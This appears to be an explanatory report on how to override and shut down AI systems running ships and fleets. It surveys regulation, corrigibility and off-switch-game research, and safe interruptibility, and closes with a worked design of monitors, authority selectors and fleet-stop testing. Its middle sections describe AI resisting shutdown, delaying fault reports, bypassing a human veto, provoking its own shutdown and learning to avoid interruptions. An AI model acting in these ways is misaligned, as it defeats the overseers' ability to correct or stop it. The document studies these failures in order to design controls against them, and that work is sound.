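The most prominent objection concerned open models, which anyone can download and run. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that a mandatory kill switch would discourage people from building on these models, because they would worry that the program could be shut down at any time. The bill's final wording largely resolves this objection, since it required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. Other parts of the bill, including possible liability for serious harm, could still have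 made companies more cautious about open releases.

Limiting the duty in this way protected open models but left out copies that people had already downloaded, which a developer can't shut down even if it withdraws the model from its own website. Requiring developers to shut down those copies too would in effect have banned open release, or forced developers to build in a remote switch that users could remove and attackers could try to trigger. People who value open models for research and competition will see the limit as essential, while those most worried about dangerous capabilities will see it as the main gap.

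Shipping would face the same choice. An owner who installs an openly released model can keep it running if the developer goes bankrupt or cuts off service, which is useful in mid-ocean. But if researchers later find a dangerous fault, the developer can't stop that copy. The owner, or the flag state acting through the owner, has to stop it.

In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom argued that it regulated models by size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. His criticism applies to ships, because a company could probably train an AI to run a cargo ship for far less than $100 million. The bill would then not have covered that AI, however many ships it controlled.

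### What the law requires in late 2026

None of the main AI laws in force in late 2026 appears to require a developer to be able to stop every copy of a model. California's later law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but does not revive the shutdown duty. New York's RAISE Act, which also focuses on safety plans and incident reports, does not take effect until January 2027.

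The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer would need a way to comply with such an order, but the Act does not require it to build and test a full shutdown beforehand. Regulators can also stop a service by suspending its permit, as California did with Cruise's robotaxis. This works only where operators need a permit, and it doesn't give them the technical means to stop safely.

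A court might go further and order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked for such an order when he sued the company over its testing on 16 November 2026, according to Inc. Russia. The complaint cites at least 80 cyber incidents. It relies on state unfair competition law and on the claim that OpenAI created a continuing threat to public safety. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and points to the stop mechanisms and round-the-clock response it has added since July.

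Even if Bonta wins, an order would bind OpenAI but not the developers of ships' AI. A shipowner who wants a fleet stop will have to write it into the contract with the developer. The contract should specify who keeps the list of copies, who may order the stop, and how often the two parties test it with the ships at sea.

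## The off-switch game: when an AI has reason to accept being overruled

The overrides and fleet stops described so far work only if the AI doesn't interfere with them. An ordinary autopilot can't interfere, because its software contains nothing about its own off switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) addresses the risk from more capable systems, which can consider disabling their shutdown code, misleading the people in charge, or creating other programs that ignore the switch. The paper defines an AI as "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps people's attempts to correct it or turn it off.

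### Why an AI might resist

Suppose the example ship's AI chooses the action with the highest expected score, and it scores points only for arriving on time. A bearing starts to run warm. If the AI reports it, an engineer will probably take over propulsion and slow the ship down. Delaying the report makes arriving on time more likely, so the AI delays it.

The AI can have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself or to dislike engineers, because almost any goal is harder to reach after being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In experiments cited by *ShutdownMod* (2026), some current language models resisted shutdown when they had not finished a task.

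### Act, wait or switch off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which an AI does better by leaving its off switch alone. Their AI tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind and three possible moves:

- Act at once, bypassing the person.
- Switch itself off.
- Tell the person what it intends and wait. The person then allows the action or switches the AI off.

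Let U be the action's value to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. A rational person who knows U allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields the greater of U and 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. This can't be less than E[U], the expected value of acting, or 0, the value of switching off.

For example, the AI could save the ship a few hours by taking a passage between two islands. It estimates a 0.8 probability that the shortcut is worth +10 to the master and a 0.2 probability that it is worth −30 because the master considers the passage too risky.

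| The AI's move | Master would welcome the shortcut (0.8) | Master would reject it (0.2) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth 6 more than acting because the master prevents an expected loss of 6 (0.2 × 30). An AI that makes this calculation gains from the master's veto, so it has no reason to disable it.

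The MASS Code's rule on changes to the voyage plan in effect makes the AI wait. The off-switch game models when an AI would choose to wait without such a rule, and so would have no reason to look for a way around one.

### Mistakes and delays

A tired master may approve a bad shortcut or reject a good one. If the master makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

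This is more than 2, the value of acting, as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The master needs to judge only slightly better than a coin toss because the possible loss is so large. If it were smaller, the AI would have less reason to wait for an unreliable master.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 10, the master would reject the good shortcut 27 per cent of the time but approve the bad one only 5 per cent. Waiting would then be worth about 5.6.

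They also derive a general formula for the advantage of waiting, Δ, when the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The AI gains more from waiting if it is unsure and the person's decisions track the action's value, and less if it already strongly favours one choice and expects the person to overrule it often.

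In the original game, waiting for the person's answer loses nothing, but at sea a delay reduces the payoff. If the reduction is c, waiting is worth 8 − 14e − c. Suppose the tide in the passage is turning and each minute of delay takes away one point. With a delay of three minutes, about what the captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues needed in an emergency, waiting is better than acting only if e is below 3/14, or about 21 per cent. With the 6.1 minutes they needed for a routine call, waiting would be worth 1.9 even if the master were perfect, which is slightly less than acting.

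A designer can reduce the harm from waiting for a human's answer by having the AI ask earlier or slow the ship while it waits. Neither may be possible when the ship must turn at the last minute to avoid a collision.

### An AI that is sure of its goal

If the AI were certain that the shortcut was worth +10, acting would yield 10 and waiting would yield 10 × (1 − e). Waiting could never be better, and it would be worse if the master ever made a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI that is certain of the person's goal has reason to wait only if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, in a different version of the game, that when the person is imperfect, the AI will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about the person's goal.

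Overconfidence has much the same effect as certainty. If the AI put the probability of a good shortcut at 0.99 instead of 0.8, it would value acting at 9.6 and waiting at 9.9 − 10.2e. It would then bypass any master who made mistakes more than about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent before.

Making the AI as unsure as possible isn't a solution, because an AI with no idea what the master wants can't pick out useful proposals. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance. It would be hard to get right on a ship, where the AI can choose from very many routes, speeds and generator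 settings.

Sometimes the AI should bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A ship's master is a trained officer with much better judgment than a toddler, but an AI that overestimates how often the master makes mistakes could bypass the master too.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an AI that regards its goal as settled and so sees a human override only as a setback. It accepts that the strongest reply to its argument is an AI built to be uncertain about its goal. It also cites Milli and colleagues, who found that when a person is imperfect, an AI that acts on the person's underlying preferences can do better than one that follows orders literally. A shipowner who measured only punctuality and fuel use might therefore prefer the less obedient AI.

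### A wrong model of what people want

The AI's decision to wait depends on its beliefs about the master, which may be wrong. If the master errs 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 7.3. But if the AI has learned from bad data that masters err half the time, it values waiting at 1 and takes the shortcut, even though this master has a good record.

Soares and colleagues raised a deeper version of this problem. Uncertainty helps only if the AI has the right method for resolving it. They imagine programmers telling an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction. The AI is unsure what satisfies people, so it investigates which drugs work best. When the programmers object, it has no reason to stop drugging people, because it treats their objection as irrelevant to what satisfies people.

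On the example ship, the designers might have defined the master's preferences as the arrival time and fuel consumption that past masters chose. If a master rejects the shortcut to keep clear of a search and rescue operation, that definition doesn't cover the reason. The AI may treat the refusal as a mistake and give less weight to the next refusal.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes a related objection. The off-switch game assumes an AI that is already trying to do what a human wants, and building such an AI is an unsolved problem.

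Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other ways to learn what the master wants might disable the switch, gather the information, and decide for itself. An AI with access to the company's emails, for example, could learn much of what the master would have told it. Restricting that access would preserve the value of asking the master but make the AI less helpful in other ways.

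### An AI that sees more than the master

In the original game, the person knows everything the AI knows. But a ship's AI might have data from hundreds of sensors, while a master ashore sees a few screens. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has information the other lacks.

In the paper's main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion program is an old or a new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

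| | Old program | New program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative. A person with version 2.0 should agree. The expected value is then (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4 if the AI runs the old program without asking and waits only with the new one. Under the best strategy, the AI therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

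Garber and colleagues prove that if one side has all the relevant information the other has, it can make every decision without loss. If a master ashore knew only what the ship's AI had reported, the AI would lose nothing by never waiting for the master's decision. Real masters would usually know more, such as how much risk the company accepts or what a port has told them by telephone. Giving the master a separate source of information about the ship would make the veto more useful.

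Giving the person more information can make the AI wait less often. In one variant of the file example, the person at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the AI always waits. When the person can see the whole number, the AI's best strategy is to act without asking on one type of program. The expected value rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person makes fewer of the decisions. Giving the AI less information can also make it wait less often.

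This happens partly because the AI's waiting gives the person information. If the AI waits only with the new program, the person can infer the program's type from being asked. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds separate penalties for asking and for human oversight. In its simplest case, an AI that asks in every situation incurs a larger total penalty, and the person learns nothing from being asked, so they may stop a good proposal. A ship's AI that sent the master every routine decision could have the same problem.

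If the AI could pass on all its observations, it could always wait without loss. But a limited increase in communication may make it wait less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra possible message changes the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting. They don't know how often such cases arise in practice. Their proofs also assume a single decision, shared goals and no loss from waiting for an answer, so they are more useful as a warning against simple fixes than as a prediction about ships.

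The strategies in which the AI bypasses the person are best only when judged by the score used in the model. If that score leaves out something the master cares about, a higher score may not be worth the loss of control.

### Compensating the AI for being shut down

Soares and colleagues studied a method that doesn't rely on the AI being unsure of its goal. They wanted an AI that would:

1. Shut down when somebody presses the button.
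2. Not prevent people from pressing it.
3. Not press it itself or cause others to.
4. Build only programs that also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise pursue its normal goal.

It is difficult to choose a score for shutdown. Suppose continuing the voyage is worth 10 points to the ship's AI. If shutdown is worth 0, the AI gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 20, the AI gains by provoking them to press it, perhaps by steering dangerously close to a buoy.

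Utility indifference, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, adds a correction to the AI's score so that the AI expects the same total whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. The correction is the score the AI would expect if nobody pressed the button, minus the score it would expect from shutdown alone. If the voyage is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 0, the AI receives 10 extra points when the master shuts it down.

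Soares and colleagues prove that such an AI shuts down when told to, and won't accept even a small loss in its normal goal just to change the chance of a shutdown. They also prove that it won't accept any loss to make the programs it builds obey the off switch. The compensation covers whatever problems follow a shutdown, so the AI has no reason to prevent those problems. If the example ship's AI wrote new software for the stern thruster, it wouldn't spend an extra second connecting that software to the off switch.

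The correction can also reward the AI for arranging its own shutdown. Suppose a voyage is worth 10 in fair weather and 0 in a storm, and both are equally likely. An AI that does nothing expects 5. If it sets up a false alarm that makes the master shut it down in every storm, the voyages without a shutdown are all in fair weather, so the compensation rises to 10 and the AI expects 10 whether or not it is shut down. Soares and colleagues think calculating the correction differently might fix this, but they consider the failure to maintain the off switch harder to solve.

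They also reject the simpler idea of penalizing the AI for deception or for blocking the button, because it would still gain from finding a form of deception that the penalty didn't cover. Defining shutdown is also a problem. An AI operating heavy machinery on a building site could endanger people by immediately letting go of the controls, just as a ship's AI could by letting go of the rudder.

*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) defends the opposite design, an AI whose goal is to be shut down. Such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, though the paper argues that this problem can be overcome. Unless that argument holds up in practice, the design would be a poor choice for a ship, because the AI might cause an emergency to get itself shut down.

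### Learning that ignores interruptions

An AI that learns from experience might learn to avoid overrides without reasoning about them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner wants the boxes brought in.

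A ship's AI could learn the same lesson if officers often took over in a particular strait and slowed the ship down. It might choose a longer route, or sail through at hours when officers rarely intervened.

In their 2016 paper, Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. Whether a system meets this definition can depend on a small detail of how it learns. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action as follows:

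- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. When an officer takes over in the strait, the officer chooses the next action. Sarsa therefore lowers its estimate for entering the strait, while Q-learning still calculates its estimate as if the best action will follow. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, but that a small change to Sarsa corrects this.

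These results apply only in the long run. The proofs for both methods require the AI to keep trying every action in every situation, which would be too dangerous on a ship near rocks. The chance that an interruption takes effect also has to start below 1 and rise gradually, so the officer's interruptions would sometimes fail early in training. A designer could train the AI in a simulator, but the guarantee would then depend on how closely the simulator matched the sea.

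Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible, including those that adjust an AI's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. They also didn't solve the case of scheduled interruptions, where the AI should prepare for the handover. For example, a ship's AI that knows an officer will take over at the harbour entrance should slow down and have the thrusters ready by then.

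Safe interruptibility also conflicts with the off-switch game. It keeps the AI from changing its behaviour because of an override, whereas in the game an override is evidence that the AI was wrong. If officers take over in the strait because the AI passes too close to fishing boats, the AI should learn from that. Orseau and Armstrong avoid the problem by assuming that the AI's rewards are already correct. A shipowner could have people review each override and decide whether the AI's goals need changing.

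### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tried to guarantee obedience without relying on the AI's uncertainty. Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every situation. The proof uses an AI that gets no reward after shutdown but can tamper with its own reward to get more than any honest action would give it.

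Nayebi instead proposes scoring five things separately and ranking them: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience. In a single round of the game, such an AI always waits for the person and leaves the switch working, regardless of what each side knows or how unreliable the person is. This avoids the reversals that Garber and colleagues found.

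A guarantee that the AI always waits for permission would be a problem in an emergency, because it would have to ask before turning away from a collision. A designer could approve some manoeuvres in advance, but would then have to decide how far that approval extends.

Nayebi also proves that an obedient AI is not necessarily beneficial. Obedience ensures a benefit only if the overseer switches the AI off whenever the available information suggests that acting would do more harm than stopping. An operator who has watched three ships for hours may not be that vigilant. If the AI learns the five scores imperfectly, the chance of a failure is at most a constant times the size of the errors, and the constant grows as the gaps between the weights shrink.

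*Corrigibility Transformation* instead describes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts shutdown and doesn't try to cause or prevent it. An extension covers new AIs that the AI creates. The method doesn't ensure that people are well enough informed to know when to shut the AI down, or that the shutdown does no harm. The original goal has to cover both, and they are the hardest parts on a ship. A designer who used this method would still have to supply the fallback states and the handover.

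Other researchers have redefined the problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines good shutdown behaviour for particular circumstances, because the right response may differ between them. It also drops the rule that an AI must never encourage people to shut it down, since an AI should do so if its own actions would lead to catastrophe. A ship's AI should be allowed to ask the master to take over if its position readings contradict one another.

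*The Oversight Game* (2025) deals with how to use limited human attention, and doesn't require the AI to be unsure of people's preferences. Its setup is closer to a remote operations centre that supervises several ships.

These guarantees don't help much if an attacker changes the AI's software. Nayebi proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary modified AI will ever resist correction, although checks over a limited period are possible. A ship therefore also needs override hardware that works without the AI's cooperation.

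## A worked design for one ship and its fleet

This design gives the example ship controls that work whether or not its AI cooperates, then extends them to a fleet of 40 ships. The design is an illustration that no shipyard has built, and its figures are invented except those from a named source. The ship has a crew and support from a remote operations centre on shore.

### Requests instead of commands

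The AI on the example ship never operates a machine directly. It sends requests such as "12 knots until 14:20" to the subsystem controllers. When a request expires, the controller goes back to the master's standing orders, so an AI that crashes can't leave an old instruction in force for hours.

The US Navy is working on a similar division for crewless vessels. Roa's *Autonomous Machinery Control Systems for Naval Unmanned Surface Vessels* describes an upper system that makes decisions for the whole mission and a machinery control system beneath it. The machinery control system carries out the upper system's directions and reports the ship's speed, heading and machinery condition. Roa wants to keep the machinery functions off the network that carries the higher-level decisions, because delays on that network could make the timing of those functions unpredictable.

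In Roa's design, the lower system accepts directions and executes them. On the example ship, something has to be able to refuse requests, because otherwise they would be no different from commands.

### The monitor and the simple controller

A small program called the monitor checks every request before it reaches a controller. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, has an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch that hands control to the simple one when the advanced one brings the system close to its safety limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The AI can propose anything, but its proposals affect the ship only while the monitor's conditions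 hold.

Fighter aircraft already use runtime assurance, with a human pilot in place of the AI. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed data only on where the aircraft was heading, not on why the pilot had stopped flying.

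For the same reason, engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time the AI changes, which may happen several times a year.

The monitor has to act before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule from states that are safe, meaning that the system can still avoid breaking a rule later. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. For a ship approaching an obstacle, a simple version of the test is

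distance ≥ v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the ship's speed, t is the time before it starts to slow down, and a is its deceleration. Suppose the example ship is moving at 12 knots (6.2 metres per second), needs 30 seconds to reverse thrust, and then slows by 0.02 metres per second every second. It needs 185 + 953 metres, or about 1,140 metres, to stop. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the gap is that small. At 1,000 metres, the water ahead is still clear but the ship can no longer stop in time. A real ship doesn't slow at a constant rate, so its figures would have to come from trials, with a margin for wind, current and load.

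The monitor can reject or reduce a single request, for example by allowing 10 knots instead of 14, and leave the AI in charge. If the AI keeps making bad requests or its data stop making sense, the monitor gives the whole function to the simple controller, which can follow a track the master has approved, slow down, hold position and drop the anchor.

Most runtime assurance checks movements, but a ship-wide AI also makes plans. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the check to high-level commands, testing whether the vehicle could still pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. The example ship's monitor would likewise test a request to arrive two hours early. For the request to pass, the ship must have enough fuel to reach port with a reserve, and a fallback state within reach all along the route.

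Roa proposes a program that calculates whether the vessel would still have enough thrust, power and steering after any single fault. He suggests placing it in the upper system, but on the example ship it belongs in the monitor, because otherwise the AI would be checking its own requests.

A monitor drawn as a separate box in the design can still fail together with the AI it monitors. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what designers must examine for shared failures, including sensors, power, processors, communications, timing and memory. The example ship's monitor therefore has its own computer, battery, position receiver and depth sounder. It also checks that each component sends a regular "heartbeat" signal and that readings are plausible, as Hobbs and colleagues recommend. If the monitor itself fails, the AI loses its authority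 and the crew get an alarm.

The monitor can enforce only the conditions that somebody has written into it. It would stop the AI from running the ship aground, but not from sailing past a life raft, unless its designers had thought of that and given it a way to detect one.

### A monitor that crews will leave on

A monitor that refused every request would be safe but useless, as *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) points out. So designers must also show that it lets good requests through.

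The developers of the F-16 system put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third, because pilots might switch off a system that interfered. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably be enough, and pilots would then have no protection. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to make the system wait until an alert pilot would already have acted.

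A shipowner could repeat that study in a simulator. If most officers turn away from a shoal with 2,000 metres to spare and the ship needs 1,140 metres to stop, the monitor can be set to intervene at 1,300 metres and will rarely need to. In a narrow harbour where officers routinely pass closer than the stopping distance, the same rule would interrupt every arrival, so the harbour needs a different one, such as a lower speed limit with a tug alongside.

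Designers also have to decide when the AI gets a function back. If the AI got it back as soon as the danger had passed, control could flip back and forth every few seconds. In what Hobbs and colleagues call a latched system, the simple controller instead stays in charge until a set condition is met. On the example ship, it stays in charge until an officer turns a switch.

### The authority selector

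The authority selector is a panel of switches on the bridge, one for each group of functions, with a duplicate in the engine control room. Each switch has three positions: AI, bridge and local. In the AI position, an electrical contact connects the monitor's output to the subsystem controllers. Turning the switch to either other position opens that contact, so no request from the AI can reach the controllers, whatever its software does.

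Each group contains functions that a person has to take over together. The manoeuvring switch, for example, covers the rudder, propellers and thrusters, and signals the power management system to keep every running generator on.

Electricity holds the contacts closed, so a power failure in the panel removes the AI's authority. But a loose wire, like the one on the Dali, could disconnect the AI just as an officer would. To guard against this, the panel has two wires for each contact and sounds an alarm if their signals differ. If a contact does open by accident, it disconnects only the AI, and the pumps, motors and generators keep their power.

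The manual controls need their own power and instruments so that they work without the AI. The wheel and engine levers run on a battery until the emergency generator starts. A small display next to them shows heading, speed, depth, rudder angle and propeller speed from sensors wired directly to it. The display is more basic than the AI's screens, but the officer can still trust it when the AI has gone wrong.

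The centre ashore has its own route to the selector. A separate radio receiver can open the AI's contacts but can't close them.

### When the AI, the crew and the shore disagree

Control on the example ship goes to the highest of these that claims it:

1. A person at the machine's local controls
2. The officer on the bridge
3. An operator ashore, if the master has handed over control or nobody is on board
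4. The simple controller
5. The AI

Anyone in the first three places can remove the AI. Only the person responsible for the function at that moment can give it back.

Suppose an operator ashore sees a ferry on radar and wants the example ship to turn to port, while the officer on the bridge wants to hold course. The operator can warn the officer and remove the AI, but can't turn the rudder. The officer may be wrong, but having two people steer the ship is worse than having one who is slightly mistaken.

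The harder case is when the AI correctly predicts that an officer is about to run the ship aground. The AI can sound an alarm and show a better course, but it can't steer against the officer. This rule will sometimes cause an accident that the AI would have prevented, and the F-16's rescue is good evidence that automation should sometimes overrule people. The design therefore makes one exception. If an officer doesn't respond to a grounding alarm, the simple controller slows the ship. A single push of a button cancels this, just as the F-16's pilots can interrupt a recovery. The exception covers an officer who has collapsed or fallen asleep, and it gives the power to slow the ship to a program that engineers can verify.

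Automatic protection of the machinery follows the same principle. The crew can override a shutdown for low cooling water pressure and accept damage to the engine, but they cannot override a shutdown for overspeed.

### Removing the AI from each subsystem

The order of removal matters because the other subsystems need electricity. In a planned shutdown, the crew go through the table from top to bottom. In an emergency, the manoeuvring switch carries out the first three steps together in less than a second.

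| Order | Subsystem | Once the AI has gone | Who gives orders next | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Power | All running generators stay on, another starts, and automatic blackout recovery keeps working | Engineer | The AI has left too little power in reserve |
| 2 | Steering | The simple controller follows the approved track until somebody moves the wheel | Officer at the wheel | Nobody notices that the wheel now works |
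| 3 | Propulsion | The propellers keep their speed, up to a local limit, until somebody moves the levers | Officer at the levers | The AI's last speed was too high |
| 4 | Ballast | Pumps stop and valves close | Chief officer | A half-finished transfer leaves the ship leaning |
| 5 | Fire protection | Detectors, alarms and running fire pumps stay on, and a person has to release any extinguishing gas | Officer at the fire panel | The AI has closed only some of the doors and dampers |

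Ballast is the only subsystem where stopping is nearly always the right response, but stopping partway through a transfer can leave the ship leaning. The chief officer therefore needs a display of the tank levels and a way to finish the transfer by hand.

Fire comes last because the AI may be partway through a useful response to one. Roa lists the steps a crewless vessel would have to take after detecting a fire, including stopping fuel pumps, closing valves and doors, shutting off ventilation and starting the water mist. If the crew removed the AI halfway through, they would need to know which steps it had finished. The fire panel therefore gets its information from switches on the doors and valves, not from the AI's own record.

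Once the AI is shut down, the ship has only ordinary automation, which still needs people. Class rules for unattended engine rooms assume that people can stay away for up to 24 hours, according to Roa. People reset machines after a shutdown, line up valves and pump out floodwater. The example ship's crew can do these jobs. A crewless ship that lost its AI would have nobody to do them, so its owner should plan to get people on board within a day.

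### The trim wheel of flight 302

A manual control that works in a test may fail in the emergency it is meant for. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the final investigation report. A faulty sensor gave a false reading of the wing's angle to the airflow, and in response, software called MCAS repeatedly moved the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

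The pilots had switches that stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser by disconnecting the stabiliser's electric motor. The pilots' own electric controls used the same motor, so the only way left to move the stabiliser was by hand, with a wheel in the cockpit.

The investigators found that turning the wheel at that speed would have taken too much force and too much time, according to SKYbrary. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* quotes them as saying that the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots if the stabiliser was 2.5 degrees or more out of position. The aircraft was already flying at about 305 knots and later exceeded its 340-knot limit.

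The pilots' natural reaction to the fault, pulling back on the control column to raise the nose, made the wheel harder to turn. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, pulling back puts a load on the screw that moves the stabiliser. The load grows with speed.

According to times published by the French investigation agency BEA, MCAS gave a command at 05:40:43 that had no effect on the stabiliser, presumably because the pilots had disconnected the motor. At 05:43:21, two minutes and 38 seconds later, another command moved it. Aviation Week says that the crew had switched the motor back on because they couldn't turn the wheel, but SKYbrary notes that the voice recording doesn't establish whether they tried it.

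Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. The NTSB argued that the pilots could have recovered by using the electric controls properly and reducing thrust, and BEA also thought their actions had contributed. But even if the NTSB is right, the wheel could serve as a backup only if the pilots kept the speed down while dealing with several other problems in an emergency.

The example ship's selector avoids one of these problems by disconnecting the software and leaving the steering motors available to the officer. The other problem calls for realistic tests. The force of water on a rudder grows roughly with the square of the ship's speed, so it is about nine times as great at 18 knots as at 6. A crew who practise emergency steering at 6 knots learn little about whether it works at 18. The owner should test each manual control under the worst load in which somebody might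 need it:

- Emergency steering at full sea speed with the ship fully loaded, on emergency power.
- Local engine control during a change from ahead to astern, with the normal cooling pumps off and the backups running.
- Hand-operated ballast valves with full tanks pressing on them.
- The anchor brake with the ship still moving at the highest speed at which the plan relies on the anchor.

Some of these tests could damage the ship, so they need open water, a tug and a gradual increase in load. If a control fails above a certain speed, the owner can fix it or write that speed into the operational envelope as a limit. The owner shouldn't list the control as a backup without stating the limit.

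### Drills and loss of skill

If the AI needs overriding only once every two years, some officers will leave the ship without ever overriding it. In a 2023 white paper on autonomous ships, ClassNK wants crews to know the limits of the automation and to be able to override it reliably. The paper doesn't specify how often they should practise.

Each officer on the example ship brings it into harbour by hand once a month. Once a quarter, the master removes the AI from one group of functions without warning, in open water, and records how long the officer needs to take effective control. These measurements replace the guess in the ship's time budget. Once a year, the crew run the ship for 24 hours with the AI off, which is long enough to reveal jobs that nobody remembers how to do, such as moving fuel between tanks.

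Drills on the ship take time and carry some risk, but a simulator can't replace all of them. It would not have revealed a seized valve, or an officer who couldn't find the selector in the dark. A simulator is better for rare and dangerous situations.

### Comparison with published guidance

Classification societies agree that people should be able to override an autonomous ship, but differ on whether this should always be possible. In Roa's comparison of their rules, DNV has a level at which software acts and a person can override it, and a higher one at which a person normally can't intervene in the function. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) keeps the ability to intervene and override even at its highest level. The example ship follows ABS. DNV's top level may suit some very fast functions, such as disconnecting a short circuit, but the protective systems, not the AI, already handle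 those.

ClassNK's white paper comes closest to the example ship's selector. It says that a supervisor should be able to override a system even when the system is within its limits, and that whoever checks the ship should look at both the design of the override and the procedure for using it. It ranks overriding as easiest for a person on board, harder for a person ashore, and hardest for another automatic system.

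ClassNK is more cautious than this design on two points. It advises against using an AI's answer without human judgment, which would rule out many of the routine requests that the monitor lets through. The monitor addresses this concern only partly at best, because it applies rules and has no judgment. ClassNK also considers it technically very difficult for software to handle a ship's emergencies, which is a good reason to keep a crew on the first ships of this kind. The simple controller would then only have to keep the ship safe for the minutes before an officer takes over.

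### Reaching 40 ships

Suppose the owner has 40 copies of the example ship and discovers a dangerous fault in the AI. If the ships have crews, the centre mainly has to get a message to 40 masters. The rest of the design assumes the harder case, in which the ships have no crews and the centre has to reach 40 selectors.

If the centre can reach each ship within ten minutes with probability 0.95, and the ships' connections fail independently, the chance of reaching all of them is

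0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

On average, two ships would be out of reach, and about a third of the time there would be three or more. To reach the whole fleet nine times out of ten, the owner would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of reaching each ship. A second connection that also works 95 per cent of the time would achieve this, but only if it never failed for the same reason as the first. Two satellite services that share an antenna mast or a power supply would do much worse.

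The owner can measure all this cheaply with a daily test. The centre sends each ship a test order that takes the same route as a real stop order but moves only a spare contact in the selector. A month of tests gives 1,200 results, enough to estimate the probability to within about one percentage point and to show whether several ships tend to drop out at the same time. The test doesn't cover what happens once the AI is no longer running the ship, so the centre also carries out a real stop on a few ships each quarter.

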